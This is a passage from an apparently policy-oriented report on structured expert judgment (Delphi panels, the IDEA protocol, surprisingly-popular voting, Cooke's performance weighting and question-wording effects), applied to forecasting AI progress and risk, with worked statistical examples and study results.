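People may also improve simply because they think about a question twice. In an earlier test, described in Dalkey's 1967 paper, 11 people reconsidered their answers without feedback and ended up as accurate as a group that had received it. But in the 1968 experiments, two groups reconsidered without feedback and neither improved. One did better on nine questions and worse on nine, and the other did better on four and worse on seven. After then receiving feedback, the second group improved (nine better, five worse) but the first did not (six better, six worse). With only 20 questions per group, differences of this size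 could easily be due to chance. A convenor who wants to know whether feedback is helping a panel would need to ask some members to reconsider without it.

Dalkey also compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of 20 questions by questionnaire and half in meetings. The meetings had a leader chosen at random and a set procedure for listing relevant facts and ways of reaching an answer. The questionnaire median was more accurate on 13 questions and the meeting's answer on seven. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so this experiment alone proves little.

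A 1966 doctoral study by Robert Campbell, which Dalkey summarises, used a task closer to real policy work. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 of them, and the forecasts of groups that could use any method were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked each group to meet and agree on figures for four or five of the indices. Discussion made most of the Delphi groups' forecasts worse and most of the other groups' forecasts better. The number of forecasts is tiny, but discussion may be most useful to people who have not yet shared what they know.

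In a controlled comparison, Dalkey found that circulating members' reasons did not make the group's answers more accurate. This is awkward for anyone who values Delphi for the reasons it collects. However, the participants were students who had only guesses to share, and Dalkey warned that the result might not apply to "hard information". An AI researcher who has just tested a new model may have plenty of such information.

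### Who changes their mind

A panel gets the benefit of averaging in the first round, before anyone sees feedback. For the average to improve again, the right members have to change their answers. Dalkey called members who kept their first answer "holdouts" and those who changed it "swingers". The holdouts tended to be close to the median and were more accurate on average than the swingers, so when the swingers moved towards the middle, they tended to pull the group's average towards the truth.

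Suppose the true figure is 100 and five members estimate 90, 100, 110, 200 and 300. Their mean is 160. If the first three hold firm and the last two move halfway to the mean, to 180 and 230, the new mean is 142, which is closer to the truth. But if the last two hold firm and the first three move halfway, to 125, 130 and 135, the mean rises to 178. The answers converge in both cases, but whether they become more accurate depends on who holds firm, and the organisers cannot tell from the answers alone whether those members are right.

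Dalkey found that students' answers were drawn to the truth, but much more strongly to the median. He concluded that the groups had converged too much. In the first round, average error rose steadily with the spread of answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, the spread shrank more than the error did, so a given spread went with a larger error than before. A panel that publishes only its final answers will therefore look better informed than it is, so it should also publish the first-round spread.

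On questions where the group's first median was already very close to the truth, revision in the second round moved it further away on average.

### The wider record

Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments that had compared Delphi with other ways of using a group in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*.

| Delphi compared with | Studies in which Delphi did better | Ties | Studies in which Delphi did worse |
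|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate answers without interaction | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

This is a good record, but a count of wins does not show how large they were, and Dalkey's own gains were small. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, so having a structure may matter more than which one is used. They also pointed out that the laboratory version often differs from the original idea in the members' expertise and the feedback they receive, and they thought that a Delphi run to the ideal specification might do better than the experiments suggest.

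The harshest criticism came from within RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi. He objected that organisers chose "experts" unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. In his view they produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also argued that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from experts'. Sackman admitted that he had not surveyed all the applications or proved that most results were invalid.

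Two replies to Sackman appeared in 1975. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, because people use Delphi to deliberate on problems for which they have no adequate model, not to collect scientific data. Peter Goldschmidt accepted that many Delphi studies were poor but denied that this discredited the method. Both replies have some force, but neither answers Sackman's most serious objection, that nobody can trust a procedure's forecasts without checking some of them against events. Rowe and Wright's count partly answers this objection for questions with known outcomes, but it still holds for long-range forecasts.

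### Two experiments on social influence

More recent experiments have tested only one part of the Delphi procedure, the effect of seeing other people's estimates. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer and some saw none. Those who saw other people's answers converged and became more confident, but their collective error did not fall much.

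Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They placed 1,360 people in online groups of 40. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of the same small number of other members. These groups' collective estimates became more accurate, because people whose first answers were good revised them less. In other groups, one central person was connected to everyone else. The group moved towards that person's estimate, which improved accuracy only if that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer.

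The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues were mainly concerned that agreement and confidence grow faster than accuracy, while Becker and colleagues mainly measured whether the average moved closer to the true answer. Both effects had already appeared among Dalkey's students, whose answers gained a little accuracy and lost much more of their spread. Becker and colleagues' 2017 experiment had far more participants, which makes a small gain easier to detect. Convenors should avoid a panel whose members all defer to one celebrated scientist, because it resembles the group in that experiment with one person at the centre, even if nobody designed it that way.

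Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that members who change their minds are most likely to be right to do so when the group is diverse and the procedure protects minority opinions.

### The IDEA protocol

Some convenors now allow the discussion that Delphi's inventors wanted to avoid, but ask members for private estimates before and after it. The best-known version is the IDEA protocol (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Members first research the question and answer it alone. They then see everyone's answers, without names, and discuss the differences, often with a facilitator. Afterwards each member gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and members don't have to agree at the end.

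For each quantity, members give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate, and say how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. One of the RAND experiments supports asking for ranges. Thirty students gave low, middle and high estimates for each of 20 questions, and after feedback the group's median improved on ten and got worse on only one. When Dalkey combined the students' ranges in experiments of this kind, the combined range was about three times as wide as the spread of single estimates, so the single estimates had left out most of the uncertainty.

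In *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers scored the answers once the outcomes were known. The groups' combined judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved on the first. Because all the groups used the protocol, the study cannot show how much of that improvement came from discussion and how much from thinking again. It does show that a panel can complete the procedure remotely, and that its answers can then be scored, which few Delphi exercises attempt to do.

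### When a Delphi panel declares consensus

Many Delphi studies on AI produce recommendations rather than forecasts. For *FUTURE-AI* (2025), Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues used a modified Delphi process with 117 experts from 50 countries to write guidance on trustworthy AI in healthcare. Over about two years, the group settled on 30 recommended practices. Such a process can show what a broad group of specialists will accept, which is useful to a regulator writing a standard, but finding out whether the practices work would require comparing hospitals that follow them with hospitals that don't.

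Delphi studies usually declare consensus when agreement passes a threshold. In *Defining Consensus* (2014), Diamond, Grant and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. Among those that used a percentage of members in agreement, the median threshold was 75%. That threshold is arbitrary, and organisers who set one after seeing the answers can decide whether the panel reached consensus.

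A panel can also reach consensus because members drop out. Suppose that in the first round 20 experts support mandatory testing of frontier models and ten oppose it. Support is 67%, below the threshold. If five opponents then leave, support in the next round is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and the panel announces a consensus although nobody has changed their mind. Dissenters have a particular reason to leave, because the usual procedure asks only them to write justifications. A report on a Delphi panel should therefore give the first-round answers of the members who left.

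### Language models as assistants and panel members

Delphi takes a lot of work between rounds, when the organisers read and summarise the comments. Language models can already do much of this. For their RAND study of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues had GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus do most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, reviewed and fact-checked the work. If models drafted the summaries for a Delphi panel, a round could take days instead of weeks, which would help because AI changes quickly. But every member relies on the same summary, so one slanted sentence could sway the whole panel. Members should be able to read the original comments as well.

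Replacing panel members with language models is a bigger step. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined forecasts from 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions about future events. The accuracy of the combined forecasts was not statistically different from that of 925 human forecasters in a tournament. But the models leaned towards "yes", giving an average probability above 50% although the outcomes split almost evenly.

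The researchers also tried something close to a Delphi round. They showed two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the median human forecast and let them revise their own. The models' accuracy improved by 17% to 28%, but a simple average of the human forecast and the model's original forecast did better. Today's models are far more capable, so the study is weak evidence of how well they forecast. The averaging result still suggests that it is sensible to collect a model's answer before showing it the panel's.

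Models are also limited as substitutes for experts on frontier AI. Governments consult people who work at or with AI companies partly for their unpublished knowledge, and a model imitating such a person can draw only on its training and what someone gives it to read.

### From almanac questions to AI

The experiments support some general practices fairly well, such as collecting private answers first, combining them statistically and limiting the influence of dominant members. These practices don't depend much on the subject. The claim that further rounds bring a panel closer to the truth is harder to apply to AI, because it depends on the better-informed members sticking to their answers. Students who remembered something useful about African telephones probably had good reason to do so. An AI researcher may stick to a forecast because of special knowledge, but also because they are publicly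 known for holding that view.

AI specialists may also make different kinds of errors from the students. The students' first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, so many of their errors could cancel out. The specialists' errors are probably more alike, and feedback from colleagues who share an assumption will tend to reinforce it.

The laboratory task was also very quick. Dalkey's students were most accurate with about 30 seconds per question, and he warned against applying that figure to complex forecasts. The students received no new facts between rounds, whereas a panel on AI might see several major model releases during a three-month Delphi. If the panel members' answers then converged, the members might be responding to one another or to the news.

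A convenor should not expect panellists to converge on every AI question. Dalkey noted some evidence that people's answers barely converge when they are expressing personal values. Disagreement can persist even on forecasts, as it did through months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A Delphi that ends with two clearly explained positions may still be more useful to an official than one that ends with a narrow range of answers.

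A standing panel could test whether Delphi works for its own subject. Each exercise could include some questions that will be resolved within six months, such as whether a model will pass a given security test by a certain date. The panel would then compare the Brier scores of first-round and final answers, and the scores of members who saw feedback with those of members who reconsidered their answers without it. After a few dozen questions, the convenors would begin to see whether the extra rounds were making the forecasts more accurate or just bringing them closer together.

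## Tests of weighting by confidence, credentials and past accuracy

The simplest way to combine a panel's answers is to count every member equally. To improve on this, a convenor needs some way of telling which members are more likely to be right. The obvious indicators are members' confidence, credentials and past accuracy, and researchers have tested each of these on questions with known answers.

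### Confidence

The Chicago panel's weighted tally helps only if surer members are more often right. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, examined when this is true. Students at the University of Haifa answered questions alone and rated their confidence. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that every student had the same average and spread, which stopped habitually confident students from winning every disagreement. Koriat then paired students of similar accuracy, for the analysis only, and took the surer member's answer to each question. The Chicago panel uses its members' raw ratings.

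In one task, 38 students saw two displays in quick succession and judged which contained an odd pattern. When the students were paired and the more confident answer was used on each trial, accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. The more confident answers beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Using the most confident answer from three students raised accuracy to 71.9%.

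The result reversed when Koriat used questions that most people get wrong. Students judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and Koriat deliberately included some misleading pairs.

| Whose answer counts | Correct, where most people were right | Correct, where most people were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The better member of the pair | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| The surer member on each question | 85.9% | 19.9% |
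| The less sure member on each question | 79.2% | 31.9% |

Koriat's explanation is that people answer by sampling from a stock of considerations they share with everyone else, and feel sure when most of the sample favors the same answer. Confidence therefore reflects how popular an answer is, and indicates accuracy only when the popular answer is correct. When two people disagree, the surer one is more likely to be right about whether Norway's capital is Oslo or Copenhagen, but more likely to be wrong about whether Australia's is Canberra or Sydney, because Sydney is the more popular answer.

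A convenor can't tell in advance whether a question is like the one about Canberra, where the common answer is wrong. Koriat thinks that following confidence still generally helps, which is reasonable for subjects like geography, where common knowledge is mostly correct. Nobody knows how many AI questions are like the Canberra one, and those are the questions on which an official most needs a panel to do better than common opinion.

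### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Sometimes a minority is better informed than the majority but no more confident. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed finding such minorities by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% if it were. Everyone knows these two figures but not which one applies, and at first they think both are equally likely.

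By Bayes' rule, someone who leans towards yes puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. That person predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes. Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% and predicts that 66% will say yes.

Of 100 people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 60 say yes and 40 say no. The correct answer is no, but yes wins even after weighting the votes by confidence, by 60 × 0.6 = 36 to 40 × 0.8 = 32. On average, people predicted that 73% would say yes, but only 60% did. "No" is more popular than people expected, so the method selects it.

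Prelec and colleagues tested this method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions diagnosed by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote and, on the 290 items with confidence ratings, 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It worked best on state capitals, with 48% fewer errors than the majority. On general knowledge the reduction was only 14%, partly because most of the predicted votes were close to an even split and gave the method little information.

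The art task is the most relevant to a panel of specialists. Art professionals judged whether 20th-century works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned towards a low price, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every member. AI forecasters who all start from the rarity of catastrophes could produce the same bias.

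The method doesn't require known answers, so a panel could use it on questions that nobody can resolve, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But Prelec and colleagues' proof assumes that members understand how opinion would divide under each possible answer. Suppose that 90 members out of 100 reject a claim and predict that 95% will reject it, while ten cranks accept the claim and correctly predict that 90% will reject it. On average, members predict that 5.5% will accept the claim. Because 10% actually do, the method selects the cranks' answer, even though the only reason for the gap is that the majority underestimated how many cranks there are. A panel could safely use the result as a reason to ask the minority for its evidence, but not to decide which answer is right.

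### Credentials

Convenors usually choose members by reputation. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested reputation in six workshops for 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. Participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on five to ten factual questions from their own field.

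The specialists agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and in every workshop people with more years of experience got higher ratings from colleagues. But those ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop. The workshops were too small for this to be strong evidence against reputation. Each had only 13 to 25 people, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. In four of the six workshops, the more highly rated people were somewhat more accurate in the final round, so reputation may help predict accuracy. Even so, the plain average of the group did about as well as its most highly rated member, or better.

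Burgman and colleagues compared specialists with one another, while other researchers have compared them with the public. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 experts and 2,086 lay people in Britain to forecast four figures for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and a virologist.

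| Figure for the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Lay median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | about 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | about 4.6 |

The experts were more accurate than the lay people on all four questions, and they also beat the quarter of the lay sample who scored highest on a numeracy test. But they were badly overconfident. For each question, participants gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the outcome, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would contain three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, and the lay people's 0.5. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media and asked for quick answers, so the results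 may not apply to scientists who formally advise a government.

Experts did less well at forecasting social trends. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, asked 86 teams of social scientists to predict 12 American trends month by month for a year. Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than 802 lay people who had seen the same data. They were more accurate on four trends: life satisfaction, political polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers.

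The organisers also compared the teams with three simple statistical methods, namely the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The teams beat all three on only one of 12 trends. Six months later, with newer data, 120 teams beat all three on five of the 12. The forecasts covered the first year of the pandemic, when past trends were an unusually poor guide. Teams with expertise in the trend they were forecasting did better than other teams, as did interdisciplinary teams and those that used simple models.

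DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found no benefit from specialising. They paid thousands of online workers to do a simple task under different incentives. They then showed 208 academics the results for three incentives and asked them to forecast 15 more. The average of the forecasts missed by 5%, compared with 8% for the typical academic, and was more accurate than 96% of the academics. Seniority, citations, field and published work on the incentive in question did not make an academic more accurate, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics.

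The academics in this study made smaller errors than undergraduates, business students and online workers when forecasting how much work people would do, but the non-experts ranked the incentives from weakest to strongest just as well. The ranking from the online workers' average forecast correlated at 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics. Specialists are therefore more useful to an official setting a budget, who needs the amounts, than to one choosing between two policies, who mainly needs the ranking.

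DellaVigna and Pope had more success identifying good forecasters by testing them. People who were accurate about one simple incentive tended to be accurate about the others, although this link was about three times as strong among the non-experts as among the academics. Using measures like this, they picked out the most promising fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, who then outperformed the academics by 15% on other forecasts. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews more than 40 signs of forecasting skill in five groups, ranked roughly from strongest to weakest, with accuracy on earlier questions first and expertise last.

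### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method of weighting experts by their past accuracy. Volcanologists, engineers and public health agencies, among others, use it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that officials relied on it during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

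The organisers write two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones they want answered, and nobody knows the answers. The seed questions come from the same field, and the organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert answers every question with three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third.

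These three numbers divide the scale into four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into the intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the departure from this pattern with the statistic

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where N is the number of seed questions, each s is the share of true values that fell into an interval, and each p is the share that should have. An empty interval adds zero. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which the organisers get from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

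Suppose there are ten seed questions, and one expert's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values. The statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) = 0.89, and the calibration score is 0.83. Another expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the four intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 of the true values. The statistic is 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444) = 15.0, and the score is 0.002.

| True values in the four intervals | Statistic | Calibration score | What went wrong |
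|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | Nothing much |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 | Ranges rather narrow |
| 0, 1, 7, 2 | 8.7 | 0.03 | Estimates mostly too low |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | Ranges far too narrow |

An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's estimates are compared with an even spread over the span of the panel's answers. This score does not depend on the true values. Halving the distance between an expert's low and high numbers roughly doubles it.

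An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose the first expert above has an information score of 1 and the overconfident one has a score of 2. Their weights are 0.83 and 0.004, so the overconfident expert gets less than 0.5% of the total weight even without a cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

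Averaging experts' probability distributions can give a different result from averaging the endpoints of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two original ranges.

Most experts do badly on the calibration test. Only 140 of the 530 experts Cooke counted in studies from 2006 to 2019 scored above 0.05, a level that about 95% of well-calibrated experts would reach. But most panels had one or two members who reached it, which is the main argument for identifying them.

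### Do the weights work on new questions?

Weights fitted to a set of seed questions will naturally do well on those questions, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, also tested them on others. When they scored the panels in 33 studies on the questions that had set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 32. They then set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and scored the panels on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later examined 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

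The weighted panels won on a score that multiplies calibration by information, which can conceal worse calibration. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. They won because their ranges were much narrower. An official mainly worried about unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer the wider, better-calibrated ranges.

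A panel's single figure is usually the average of its members' best guesses. In the same data, most of the improvement over this method came from asking for ranges and averaging the distributions. Cooke and colleagues found that the average of best guesses had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. Weighting by performance therefore reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while both kinds of combined distribution had medians close to the correct number, 200.

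In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) warned that some experts' single-number forecasts miss by so much that the average may never stabilize, even as more forecasts are added.

Critics have found equal weights harder to beat. They leave out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and score the panel on the missing one. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they analysed 40.

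Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts have done equally well. If a critic leaves out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the weight of the second. The panel then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the critic scores it on the omitted toss, which landed tails. If the critic leaves out a head instead, the panel gives heads only a 32% chance and is scored on a toss that landed heads.

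This objection to the test is fair, but it also shows that the weights are unstable when they depend on so few questions. Colson and Cooke report that removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. Cooke also has an interest in the method's success. However, Eggstaff and colleagues, who tried every possible split in 62 earlier studies, also found in favour of performance weights.

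### Equal or unequal weights

A simple example shows why equal weights are hard to beat. Suppose two experts make independent errors, with variances of 1 and 2. The error of their plain average has a variance of 0.75. The best weights, two-thirds for the better expert and one-third for the other, reduce it only to 0.67. If the convenor mistakenly gives the larger weight to the worse expert, the variance rises to 1. The loss from a mistake is three times the gain from being right, so the convenor would have to be more than 75% sure which expert is better before using those weights.

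Weighting helps much more when experts differ greatly. If the second expert's errors had a variance of 9, the plain average would have a variance of 2.5, and the best weights would reduce it to 0.9. Cooke's calibration data look more like this second case, since the scores of the best and worst experts on a panel usually differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

It also matters whether differences in accuracy between members last. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel. If the good scores had been luck, the differences would have been just as large after the swaps. They were smaller, and the odds of this happening by chance were less than one in 100,000. But each panel answered its questions in a single study, so the test cannot show whether the same people would be the most accurate members of a standing panel several years later. In the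 Forecasting Collaborative's tournaments, only one of the top teams from the first was among the winners of the second, which began six months later.

### Seed questions for AI

All the evidence for the classical model comes from using some seed questions to predict performance on others. As Colson and Cooke point out, organisers rarely learn the answers to their target questions, so they usually cannot check whether the weights improved the panel's estimates for those questions. The method therefore depends on the seed questions resembling the target questions. Similar seed questions are easier to find for a volcano that erupts repeatedly than for AI.

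A convenor could easily write seed questions about AI benchmark scores, release dates or company spending, which resolve within months. But governments also want to know whether AI will help someone kill thousands of people, or whether a system will escape its developers' control. The answers depend on attackers, defenders and institutions as well as on what the models can do, and very few resolved questions involve all of these. A panel member who predicts benchmark scores very accurately may know nothing about how terrorist groups choose their weapons.

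Waiting for panel members to build a track record on catastrophes would not help much in deciding how to weight them. Suppose one member puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and ten years pass without one. The first member would have a much better Brier score, but ten years without a catastrophe had a 90% chance if the first member is right and a 35% chance if the second is. That outcome is only 2.6 times as likely under the first member's estimate, which is too small a difference to justify ignoring the second member.

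Atanasov and Himmelstein discuss signs of skill that are available before questions resolve, including how often forecasters update their estimates, how they score on reasoning tests and how close they are to the group's consensus. Weighting by closeness to the consensus is risky for a panel on AI, because it would give less weight to members who are right when most of their colleagues are wrong.

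A better approach is to break the target question into parts and look for seed questions about each part. Some parts are closely related to questions that resolve soon, such as how a new model performs in a hacking test or how long companies take to fix a security flaw. With a few dozen results, a convenor could reasonably give more weight to the members who forecast them well, but only on those parts. Equal weights are safer for the question of whether anyone will attempt a catastrophic attack, because no member has a relevant record.

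## How question wording changes expert answers

If a question's wording pushes people towards later dates or higher risks, it affects most of the panel the same way, so neither weighting the answers nor adding members removes the error. Researchers measure such effects by giving different wordings to randomly chosen parts of a group. If the parts' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is the likely cause.

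### One event with two dates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked some of the researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The two forecasts were 69 years apart, and earlier surveys with the same wordings had produced larger gaps.

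| Survey | Year with a 50% chance, every task | Year with a 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The wording even affected whether forecasts moved earlier or later. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later. The two dates first moved clearly in the same direction in 2023.

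Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and the two sets of questions differed in other ways too. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Because these differences occurred together, the survey can't show which of them mattered.

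The researchers also varied the form of the answer. Half the participants gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The forecast for the automation of every task reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers, which show the same contradiction. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%.

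Readers mostly heard about the earlier of the two headline dates, the one for tasks rather than occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski recommends pooling the two wordings, which gives a median of 2073, and reporting a range from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The range is useful because it shows how uncertain the forecast is. The pooled median is harder to defend, since the data give no reason to think the truth lies halfway between two inconsistent answers.

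### Newer surveys and changing definitions

The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. The group behind the survey repeated it in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Other surveys have published newer dates, but for different events.

The term "high-level machine intelligence" has changed meaning several times. Müller and Bostrom used it in 2012 and 2013 for a machine that could carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human, as they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, and whether they were counting professions or the people who work in them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that set the threshold at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how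 AI will progress in 2026* uses a similar term, "human-level machine intelligence", which covers only cognitive tasks.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans | 2116 |
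| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Every cognitive task, better than humans | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different people answered each survey, so the table can't isolate the effect of wording. The 2050 forecast leaves out physical work, which the 2047 forecast from another survey includes. A reader who compared only the dates could therefore conclude too quickly that expert opinion had barely changed in three years.

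LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that the event happens before 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The institute's conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point at about 2057. Dropping the words "if this happens before 2100" would therefore make the forecast about seven years too early.

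### A forecast of a vote, published as a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked members what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first published this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

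Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, a member who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" answers 30 whether they are barely confident in that figure or nearly certain of it.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. In a slightly rounded version of the example, a member gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and that 20% will choose it even if it does not. The share they should expect is

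0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

The institute scored answers by squared error, so this member's best answer is 35%, even though they believe the chance of rapid progress is 23%. Under a rule that scored absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. Inferring a member's belief from their answer is more worrying. Under the same assumptions about the panel, a member who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance.

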